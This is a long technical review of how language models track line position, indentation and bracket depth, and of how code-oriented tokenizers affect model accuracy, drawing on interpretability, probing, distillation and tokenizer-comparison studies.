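Token lengths are available from the start, because the embeddings of tokens with different lengths differ systematically. Heads in the first two layers then turn these lengths into a total. Like the imagined head that counts spaces, they use the last line break as a reference point. For the first s tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break. After that it spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. Since a typical token has about four characters, its output amounts to a rough estimate:

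```
all attention on the line break:   about 4 × s characters
no attention on the line break:    about 4 × (s + r) characters
```

A head with s = 4 and r = 8 would indicate 16 characters in the first case and 48 in the second. The head also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head has its own s and r, so together the heads cover the whole line. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes trained after the second layer still have a typical error of about five characters.

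### Comparing the count with the limit

Haiku does not store the count as one number that grows along a single direction. Such a number would be hard to compare with the limit, because an attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. With a count i and a limit k stored as plain numbers, the result is i × k, which simply grows with both and gives no signal when they are close. If the model stores them as angles on a circle, the result is

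```
match = cos(angle of i − angle of k)
```

The match between the two vectors is strongest when the character count equals the limit. Rotating one of the vectors by a fixed angle moves the peak to a count a few characters short of the limit.

The curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku is more twisted than a circle, which keeps neighbouring counts apart. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the average vectors for the 150 possible counts. Ten sparse-autoencoder-style features divide up the curve. Each is active over a range of positions, and the ranges are wider later in the line.

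Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the line break that ends it. Attention heads that the paper calls boundary heads rotate the two curves against each other and attend to the line break when the current count is slightly below that width. A single boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. Features that detect the approaching limit appear about a third of the way through the model.

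The last step comes much later, at about 90% of the model's depth. There, the model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, this boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that Haiku uses the count by replacing the part of the vector that represents it. Haiku's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Deleting that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. They did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

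These heads are at the very start of the model, near the depth where Llama 2 joins the pieces of split words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "perception" describes the early layers better than "detokenization", because these layers measure the text as much as they assemble words.

### Would the same heads measure an indent?

Later layers could, in principle, work out a line's indentation from its character count. Gurnee and colleagues define the count at a token as the number of characters since the last line break, including the token's own. When " print" follows a three-space token at the start of a line, the count is 3 + 6 = 9, and subtracting the five letters of "print" leaves an indent of four. If the heads handle whitespace tokens as they handle words, the indent would be available within a few layers under any tokenizer that preserves it.

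The study used prose with no indentation. A typical error of five characters is more than one level of indentation in most Python code. The error is probably smaller near the start of a line, where the features are narrower, but the study gives no figure for it. Long runs of spaces could also cause errors, because an eleven-space token is much longer than the four-character average the heads rely on.

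In the output of Git, a version-control tool, the string `@@` marks the start of a changed section, and some counting heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to `@@` instead. Inserting `@@` into ordinary prose disrupted Haiku's prediction of the line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Counting in real code may therefore use reference points other than line breaks.

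The study also describes features for the rows and columns of Markdown tables, but none for indentation. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress on understanding line breaking when they first tried using only probes and patching, partly because they did not expect the model to represent line width only at line breaks. A probe could miss indentation features in the same way if it read from the wrong token.

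### Line position in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the study on open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 |
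| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 |

In Haiku, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. In the open models, the probes were less accurate, and the best layer always came after the first two. If positions are spread evenly over a 150-character line, an R² of 0.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 20 characters. This is far too coarse for indentation, though a probe that predicts a single number may miss detail that the curve contains.

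Better probe results did not always come with better predictions. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, yet the smaller model predicted only 36.1% of the line breaks and the larger one 63.8%. GPT-2 did badly at every size, and its largest version predicted only 19.7%, so scale alone doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

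Although the models in the table have different tokenizers, we can learn little about indentation from this comparison because wrapped prose has almost no runs of spaces. The comparison does give another reason to doubt machine-written feature labels. Sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 contain features that respond to particular positions in a line, including one that peaks near character 62, but the automatic labels often omitted position.

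### Bracket depth in Python

Brackets also give information about structure, and in Python a model needs them to know whether an indent counts. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained probes to read bracket depth from real Python functions. A script labeled each token with the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, counted from the start of the function through the token's last visible character.

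The probes read two small models, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M. Mamba uses a running memory instead of attention. At the input layer, the probe was right for 85.9% of tokens in Pythia and 81.6% in Mamba. Its accuracy came within one percentage point of its best 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's.

The starting point is high largely because most code is shallow, so a probe can do well by guessing a common depth. If 85 of 100 tokens have depth zero, ten have depth one and five have depth two, a probe that always predicts zero is right 85% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the three depths, is only 33%. In Jiang's data the two measures differ by up to 55 points, and only seven of the sixteen possible labels occurred in 2,000 stretches of code. Jiang therefore draws conclusions only about how early each model approaches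 its best result, not about how well either model represents depth.

Even the 55% figure needs care. Jiang stopped fine-tuning once a model reached 90% accuracy on the labels, so the whole climb from 85.9% may be only a few points, which makes a one-point margin fairly generous. More importantly, the fine-tuning taught the models to predict the same label that the probes read, so the result shows where a model computes bracket depth after training on that task. A model trained only to predict text might compute it elsewhere, or less well. The script also counted brackets inside strings and comments, which Python ignores.

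Artificial bracket sequences show how a model can get the depth so early. In a four-layer transformer that Jiang trained from scratch, the heads of the first layer spread their attention almost evenly over everything so far, with some preference for recent tokens. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, an even average over t tokens is

```
average = (opening − closing) / t
```

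The depth is t times this average, and the MLP can recover it. A linear probe predicted the depth with 99% accuracy after that first layer. Indentation would need a different procedure. Each new line begins with its full indent, so the model doesn't need a running total, but it has to find the start of the current line and the earlier lines to compare it with.

Jiang mainly warns against a common use of such probes. Researchers often delete the direction that a probe uses and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the information. When Jiang trained new probes after the deletion, they recovered the original accuracy, so the information was still there in other directions. Deletion also did the most damage in an earlier layer than the one with the most accurate probe. On artificial brackets, the probe for Pythia 160M was most accurate in layer 11, the last, where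 deleting its direction removed 19% of the model's accuracy above chance. The same deletion in layer 7 removed 30%, although this figure varied widely between training runs. In Pythia 410M and Mamba, the greatest damage also came before the layer where the probe was most accurate.

### Writing the right number of closing brackets

To write correct code, the model must both encode the depth and use it to predict the right token. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) examined the second step in Code Llama 7B in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*. They gave the model 168 unfinished lines of Python, such as `print(str(str(12`, each preceded by a comment describing what the line should do.

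Code Llama's tokenizer makes closing brackets harder to predict because its vocabulary has single tokens for "))", ")))" and "))))", so the model has to predict the correct number all at once. If each bracket were a separate token, the model would only have to determine at each step whether any bracket was still open.

The model was right on every line that needed two or four closing brackets in the final token, but on only 76.2% of those that needed three. All the failures came from lines with nine to eleven opening brackets. The lines that needed four closing brackets had at most eight opening ones, which probably explains why they were easier.

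Miller and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layer at which the right token emerged. For two closing brackets, it typically entered the ten most likely tokens at layer 18 of 32 and became the most likely at layer 25. For three or four, it became the most likely only in the final layers. The model could still represent the bracket depth many layers earlier, since the logit lens detects only what the model is about to output.

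Head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open. Head 0 raises the probability of the correct number of brackets. Head 24 always raises the probability of "))", which helps when two brackets are needed and hurts when three or four are. Miller and colleagues inferred these roles from where the heads attend and what they add to the output, but did not switch the heads off to check.

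They suggest that similar counting might handle Python's indentation, but leave this to future work. A single decrease in indentation can close several Python blocks, just as "))" closes two calls at once. However, the new indent indicates how many levels remain open, while the bracket token indicates how many to close, so a head that is good at one task would not necessarily be good at the other.

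### When training teaches the wrong whitespace

The clearest evidence that whitespace tokens can damage a program comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". If the two have different tokenizers, the teacher's probabilities have to be translated into the student's vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) does this by comparing the tokens' bytes. Each teacher token's probability goes to the longest student token that it starts with. For example, if the student has no token for "then" or "they", the probabilities of both go to "the".

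The method worked well overall but went wrong in one case, when the student model, Qwen3.5-2B, learned from the teacher, GLM-Z1-9B, on equal numbers of mathematics and programming problems. The student's programs improved during the first pass through the data and got worse during the second. The share of programs with block-level indentation errors rose to 84%, and the share that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. Its performance in mathematics stayed stable.

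The programs were still valid Python, but lines had moved into the wrong block. Moving `log()` under an `if`, for example, changes when it runs without causing a syntax error. Checking only whether the code parses would have missed the problem.

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to positions where the student's token consists entirely of spaces or tabs. The teacher's probabilities for ordinary words show which text it is more likely to write, but for whitespace they also reflect how its tokenizer divides a run of spaces. A four-space token could be a complete indent for one tokenizer and the first part of an eight-space indent for another, so a probability copied between them can represent the wrong indentation depth. At a quarter of the whitespace positions, the translated target gave less than half its probability to the token the student had written.

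Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse by ignoring those whitespace positions during training, although they made up only about 3.5% of the positions in code. The student finished with no block-level indentation errors. They also tried ignoring the same number of random non-whitespace positions. The score for working code still fell late in training, ending at 0.11, compared with 0.17 when whitespace was ignored and below 0.06 when nothing was ignored. Ignoring random positions therefore recovered at most part of the loss.

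This result comes from one pair of models and one training method. Three other distillation methods, none of which matches bytes exactly, showed no comparable collapse on the same problems. The experiment measured only the student's output, not its internals, so it can't show whether the student misread existing indents or only chose the wrong ones for new lines. Still, the student's tokenizer never changed, and training signals based on how another tokenizer splits spaces were enough to spoil the block structure of its programs.

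### What happens without optional formatting

Java, C++ and C# mark blocks and statements with braces and semicolons, which is presumably why models did about as well when Pan and colleagues removed the optional formatting.

The same experiment isn't possible in Python because indentation and line breaks are part of its grammar. In a separate count of real source files with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Pan and colleagues found that removing all optional formatting reduced the token count by 14.7% in Java and 13.2% in C++ and C#, but only 4.0% in Python. The stable accuracy on Python therefore applies only to changes in spaces within lines, like Li and colleagues' spacing rewrites, and does not show whether models need indentation.

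The models' own output is more informative about layout. Pan and colleagues estimate that unformatted input shortened the completions by only 2.9%, and they conclude that models keep writing in a familiar style whatever the input looks like. A model has to derive the depth from the braces to indent a new line of Java correctly when the surrounding code has no indentation. If the indents in the completions were correct, that would suggest that the models can turn bracket depth into whitespace. The tests could not check this because Java ignores indentation.

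Models can also drop the formatting on request. With a carefully written prompt, GPT-4o produced 27.2% fewer output tokens in the three brace languages and kept its accuracy. Gemini 1.5 often removed whitespace that the grammar requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. C++ ignores most line breaks but needs those that end instructions such as `#include`, so a model has to distinguish required whitespace from optional whitespace.

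Models may still use indentation in Java when it is present. Indentation and braces normally agree, so a model could use both and fall back on one when the other is missing. Testing a model on Java code whose indentation contradicts its braces would show which one it follows. If its predictions followed the indentation, later layers would be relying on whitespace even though the Java compiler discards it.

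## Do tokenizers designed for code produce better models?

In controlled comparisons, tokenizers designed for code have shortened token sequences but have rarely made models better at writing programs. Removing the pre-tokenization rules altogether seemed to do harm and, on a single benchmark, so did letting a token combine punctuation with a line break. Neither change mainly concerns how names are split.

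The comparisons below test the early layers only indirectly, because none of them measured those layers. A tokenizer that splits `sortedLst` better should add little accuracy if the model already joins the pieces reliably and with little computation. It should help more if joining often fails or takes up layers that the model needs for other work. A new tokenizer also changes how punctuation, digits and whitespace are split, and how many tokens the model reads, so a small gain is consistent with easy joining but doesn't prove it.

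It isn't obvious how a tokenizer should handle names. It can keep a name whole, so the model has nothing to join, or cut it only between its words, which may produce more pieces but keeps each one meaningful. GPT-4o's rule takes the second approach.

### Changing the tokenizer of a trained model

In 2020, the tokenizer for CuBERT, an early model of Python code, split names explicitly and gave indentation its own tokens. Other researchers later split identifiers before running BPE. Dagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chirkova and Troshin in which custom tokenizers shortened code by up to 17% without making PLBART, a model for understanding and generating code, any worse.

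Dagan and colleagues ran a larger test. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had read a trillion tokens of general text with Llama's tokenizer, gave it a new tokenizer, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. They repeated this with a second starting model, which had already had 500 billion tokens of code training. All the tokenizers had 32,000 entries. The new ones learned their vocabularies from text that was 70% code, and they differed in their pre-tokenization rule:

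- **GPT-4's rule**, which lets a full stop or a bracket attach to the word after it;
- **Punct**, a simpler rule that keeps full stops and tabs off the front of words and drops the special treatment of English contractions;
- **no rule**, so that a token can run across spaces and punctuation.

The table shows code length in tokens, relative to Llama's tokenizer, and the percentage of generated programs that passed the HumanEval and MBPP tests.

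| Tokenizer | Relative length | HumanEval, general start | MBPP, general start | HumanEval, code start | MBPP, code start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's own | 1.00 | 20.5 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 30.1 |
| Punct | 0.86 | 21.1 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4's rule | 0.81 | 20.5 | 27.2 | 21.2 | 28.9 |
| No rule | 0.69 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

Punct looked slightly better than Llama's tokenizer when training started from a general model and slightly worse when it started from a code model. It also showed no advantage in Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters, where it scored 30.4% on HumanEval and 41.4% on MBPP. GPT-4's rule scored 30.8% and 42.6%, and Code Llama, which kept the original tokenizer, scored 32.1% and 41.9%. Dagan and colleagues conclude that changing the tokenizer made no significant difference to accuracy at that size.

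Dropping the rule hurt performance, even though the shorter sequences let the model read roughly 45% more code in the same number of tokens (1 / 0.69). One possible reason is that tokens that ignore every boundary fuse a name with whatever surrounds it, so the same name reaches the model in many unrelated forms. Dagan and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and therefore does less on a shorter sequence. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. From the code start, the scores rank in the same order as the sequence lengths.

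A model also needs a lot of training to adapt to a new tokenizer. After 5 billion tokens, the model with Punct was far behind the one that kept Llama's tokenizer, and it caught up only after about 50 billion. A team that fine-tunes briefly on code would therefore lose accuracy by switching, however well the new tokenizer splits names.

### Larger vocabularies and shorter code

Varying the vocabulary size is another way to examine how much joining split names hurts a model, because a larger vocabulary can hold more whole names. Dagan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4's rule and four vocabulary sizes.

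| Vocabulary | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20.5 | 27.2 |
| 64,000 | 20.6 | 27.6 |
| 128,000 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| 256,000 | 20.5 | 27.6 |

Increasing the vocabulary size eightfold barely changed model performance. This is some evidence that split names are not a serious burden. But each entry in a larger vocabulary also appears less often in training, which could cancel a gain from having fewer names to reassemble.

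The saving in length is real in any case. A relative length of 0.81 means that a context window of fixed size holds about 23% more code, and generation needs fewer steps. The price is memory, because each new entry needs one vector at the input and another at the output:

```
extra parameters = 2 × vector length × extra entries
```

For Llama 2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 80,000 entries adds 2 × 4,096 × 48,000, or about 393 million parameters, roughly 6% of the model. The larger vocabulary also shortens sequences, which saves memory because the model stores vectors for every token it has read. Dagan and colleagues calculate that it saves more memory than it uses with long inputs or many simultaneous users, but not with short single requests. They recommend GPT-4's rule over Punct for its better compression, not for accuracy.

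### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Changing the tokenizer partway through training leaves a model with layers trained on the old splits. Training from scratch avoids this. Altıntaş and colleagues did so with 14 existing tokenizers and models of about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They gave tokens shared by several vocabularies the same starting embedding in each model, so that random differences at the start wouldn't distort the comparison.

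These models provide little evidence about code, since they were trained on web pages in five languages and tested on general, mathematical and scientific questions. However, the model with ByT5's tokenizer, which reads single bytes, lost much less accuracy on misspellings and other disturbed text than models with standard tokenizers did. This doesn't mean its overall accuracy was higher. It never receives a whole word, and within its budget of 100 billion tokens it read about 100 GB of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer read 471 GB. So a model that has to assemble every word can be robust to disturbed text, at least when it has trained that way from the start.

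Meister ran the closest test for code, training models with 1.27 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 billion tokens, half mathematics and half code by volume. Only the tokenizer differed between models. Meister then checked which tokenizer properties were associated with better results.

The 24 models with Meister's own tokenizers scored similarly on HumanEval, solving between 13.4% and 17.7% of its 164 problems, a difference of only seven problems. Their scores varied more on MBPP, from 0% to 25% of its 500 problems. The table shows some of these models and two that use existing tokenizers. Meister's tokenizers in the table learned their vocabularies from the mixed text with about 15% code, except for the one marked "half code".

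| Tokenizer | Cuts names at capitals | Alignment with grammar | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation of Claude's rule | yes | 0.748 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Every punctuation mark separate | no | 1.000 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
| Approximation of Claude's rule, normalized characters | yes | 0.748 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| "Clean" rule, normalized characters | no | 0.749 | 21.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o's rule | yes | 0.545 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
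| GPT-4o's rule, half code | yes | 0.516 | 1.6 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3 | no | 0.511 | 8.2 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | yes | 0.535 | 0.0 | 15.2 |

The first four rows allow a rough test of whether it helps to cut names between their words. They form two pairs, each with one tokenizer that cuts at capitals and one that doesn't. Within each pair, the HumanEval scores are identical and the MBPP scores differ by at most two points. When Meister retrained the same configuration with a different random seed, MBPP scores varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 9 points (√2 × 6.4), so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. The rules in each pair also differ in other ways, such as how they treat digits or punctuation, and these differences could be cancelling out an effect of the cuts.

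Raising the share of code in the vocabulary's training text from 15% to 50% didn't help either. Meister measured how many bits a model needs, on average, to predict each byte of unseen code, where fewer is better. With GPT-4o's rule, the model needed 0.399 bits when the vocabulary came from English text only, 0.377 when it came from the mixed text with 15% code, and 0.380 when half the text was code. Including some code therefore seems useful.

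### Which properties predicted accuracy?

Identifier fragmentation, the share of identifier occurrences that take more than one token, did not predict MBPP scores. Its rank correlation with them was −0.21 across 19 tokenizers. A negative correlation is what one would expect if splitting hurt performance. But with so few tokenizers, a correlation must reach about 0.46 in magnitude to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

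In a separate set of models, trained mainly on natural language, more fragmented variable names did correlate with worse prediction of ordinary text (0.53), but the fragmentation probably wasn't the cause. Some of the tokenizers used Unigram, a different method of choosing a vocabulary, which was associated with both more fragmented names and worse prediction. Among the plain BPE tokenizers, the correlation was −0.03.

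No one has published a correlation between indentation consistency and code accuracy. Meister reports a significant correlation with MBPP scores for only one code-structure measure, syntax-tree alignment, which is the share of grammatical units that start and end at token boundaries. The correlation was 0.61 across the same 19 tokenizers.

That looks like support for tokenizers that follow the grammar, but Meister attributes the correlation to line breaks instead. GPT-4o's rule allows tokens that combine punctuation with a line break, and tokenizers that have them also tend to have lower alignment. Three results point to the line breaks:

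- Models whose tokenizers had at least one token combining punctuation with a following line break averaged 7.5% on MBPP. Models without such tokens averaged 22.6%.
- After Meister adjusted for the number of vocabulary entries containing a line break, the correlation with alignment fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant. Among the seven tokenizers with GPT-4o's rule, it even turned slightly negative (−0.25).
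- Two tokenizers differed only in whether a merge could cross a line break. Their alignment was practically the same, but the model whose tokenizer allowed such merges scored 1.6% and the other 21.6%.

Even this probably doesn't reflect programming ability. One model with a Unigram tokenizer solved none of the 500 MBPP problems but 22 of the 164 in HumanEval, so it could evidently write working Python. Its zero on MBPP seems more likely to come from the way line breaks occur in the prompts or answers than from a general failure to code.

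The early layers can combine the pieces of a split name, but combining doesn't help when one token holds a bracket, a colon and a line break. The model then has to separate the three characters within a single vector, and when it writes code it has to choose all three at once. A prompt can also end in the middle of what would normally be one token, for instance after the ")" of "):". The model has rarely seen a lone ")" in that position and may fail to continue with the colon. Dagan and colleagues, like Meister, corrected for this with token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model write its characters again. Dagan and colleagues found that omitting this correction hurt performance most for the tokenizer with no pre-tokenization rule.

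### Comparing models on the same problem

A correlation over whole models can miss an effect that depends on the names in a particular program. Suppose the solution to one problem uses `sortedLst` and the solution to another uses `total`. If splitting hurts, a model whose tokenizer breaks up `sortedLst` should do worse than usual on the first problem but not on the second. Meister tested this by fitting, in essence,

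```
log-odds that model m solves problem p
    = difficulty of p + ability of m + β × (how m's tokenizer splits p)
```

The first two terms account for differences in problem difficulty and model ability, so β measures the association between the splits and success. Meister tried nine measures, including identifier fragmentation and alignment, and computed each on both the problem's prompt and its reference solution.

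None of the 53 fits to Meister's 20 models gave a significant β. Among the single-benchmark fits, the closest to significance was for identifier fragmentation in MBPP's reference solutions (corrected p = 0.087). The results were the same for five public code models, including StarCoder2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and CodeGemma-2B.

This is the best evidence so far that splitting names does little harm to trained models' performance, because it compares models on the same problem and counts the names relevant to that problem. However, a model that solves a problem may use different names from the reference solution, so the measured splits only partly match the ones it processed. MBPP and HumanEval also consist of short exercises with few names like `mergedInvoiceLst`, which a large project might use hundreds of times.

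The design of Meister's models is a further reason for caution. According to the model card on Hugging Face, they have a gate that mixes in the previous token, which most language models lack. The position of "st" might therefore receive information about "L" without an attention head moving it there. In alternate layers, the models also add a learned vector for each token to the values that attention copies, which could help them keep track of the exact pieces. Both features may make joining or copying easier than in Llama or GPT-2, and so make bad splits seem less harmful than they are in other models.

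The 220 models that Meister released would allow a direct test. Within each training regime, the models were trained on the same documents in the same order, but with different tokenizers. For names that one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits, a researcher could use probing or patching to find the layer at which the representation of the last piece encodes the whole name. If models with more fragmented names needed more layers to do this but reached the same accuracy, that would be evidence that splitting names does create extra work, but too little to reduce accuracy.

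### Keeping whole names in the vocabulary

The opposite approach is to give common names their own tokens, so that the model doesn't have to join the pieces. BoundlessBPE, Schmidt and colleagues' method for rejoining chunks, could do this for `toString` even when a rule splits text at capitals, but there are no accuracy figures for code.

Meister does have results for SuperBPE, a related method that first learns an ordinary vocabulary and then adds merges under a looser rule, which lets tokens span several words. With GPT-4o's rule, SuperBPE scored 6.8% on MBPP and 15.9% on HumanEval, compared with 17.4% and 16.5% for plain BPE. The difference on MBPP is only slightly larger than the standard deviation for two single runs. SuperBPE's extra merges also aren't limited to names, and they lowered alignment from 0.545 to 0.416, so the comparison is a poor guide to how BoundlessBPE would perform.

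Lesci and colleagues, cited by Meister, found that adding a string to the vocabulary can raise the probability a model gives it by up to 17 times, compared with writing it as two tokens. This might be useful for `toString`, but a name from a single project would mostly waste a vocabulary entry. BPE does add such names, because it counts how often a string occurs, not how many projects it occurs in.

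In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) report that entry 48,263 in StarCoder2's vocabulary is a long camelCase name built from the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", with "ipsum" misspelled as "ipum". Hardly any other program will contain it. The fragments that BPE merged to form the name take up more entries, many of them just as useless.

Tokens like this are under-trained: the model saw them too rarely in training to learn useful embeddings for them. Chizhov and colleagues looked for such tokens by comparing each token's embedding with those of tokens known to be unused, and examined the 2% that were most similar. In StarCoder2, whose vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, 44% of these candidates were whole or partial names of variables and functions. The figure was 1.2% for CodeGemma and 0.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose much larger vocabularies cover more human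 languages and whose candidates were mostly non-Latin text. Because the method always selects 2% of tokens, these percentages show what kind of token is worst trained in each model, but not how many under-trained tokens it has.

Representing an identifier as one under-trained token can be worse than splitting it. The early layers can combine familiar pieces, but a single, nearly untrained embedding gives them almost no usable information about the name, and its spelling isn't visible in the input either.

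Chizhov and colleagues changed BPE to take account of where a string occurs. In one version, a pair of symbols no longer competes on its frequency F alone but on

```
priority = F × log R      (R = number of repositories containing the pair)
```

A pair that occurs 10,000 times in one repository gets a priority of zero, since log 1 = 0, while one that occurs 500 times across 100 repositories gets about 2,300. Another version skips any merge found in too few repositories. This is safe because any longer string built on a skipped merge can't occur in more repositories than the merge itself.

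On Java files from recent projects, a tokenizer that skipped merges found in fewer than 20 repositories used 20,741 vocabulary entries, compared with 19,585 for ordinary BPE. On Python files, it used 17,932, compared with 17,208. Compression improved very slightly in both languages. In small models that Chizhov and colleagues trained, the changes also substantially reduced the number of under-trained tokens. These results aren't evidence that the models write better programs, but they do suggest that a code tokenizer should keep whole names only if many projects use them and leave the early layers to reassemble the rest.

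### Adding names to a finished model

When a tokenizer changes, the initial embeddings of new tokens affect the model's performance. Dagan and colleagues normally initialised each new token's embedding from those of its old pieces. Without this step, the model's score fell from 20.5% to 18.4% on HumanEval and from 27.2% to 25.0% on MBPP, even after 500 billion tokens of further training. A model that already joins pieces well could supply the new embeddings itself.

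Averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces leaves out how the early layers combine them. In *From Tokens to Words*, the joined vectors worked better as embeddings than the averages did. That method leaves a word split if no layer's vector yields the whole word.

*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) develops this into a method for choosing and initialising new vocabulary entries. For each layer, the method uses tokens already in the vocabulary to learn a transformation from internal vectors to embeddings. It then applies the transformation to the vector of a successfully joined item. The best results came from the earliest layer at which joining succeeded. Averaging over all the successful layers was worse, perhaps because later layers mix in information about the context and the next token.

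The finding fits the view that early layers build something close to a word's embedding. It is unclear whether it holds for identifiers, and the selection step could limit its use there. Names such as `toString`, which appear in thousands of projects in the training data, should pass easily. A name found only in one company's code might fail, although that company's programmers would gain the most from encoding it in fewer tokens. The company could still add the name to the vocabulary with an averaged embedding and fine-tune the model on its own code, where the name would occur often enough for the model to learn it.
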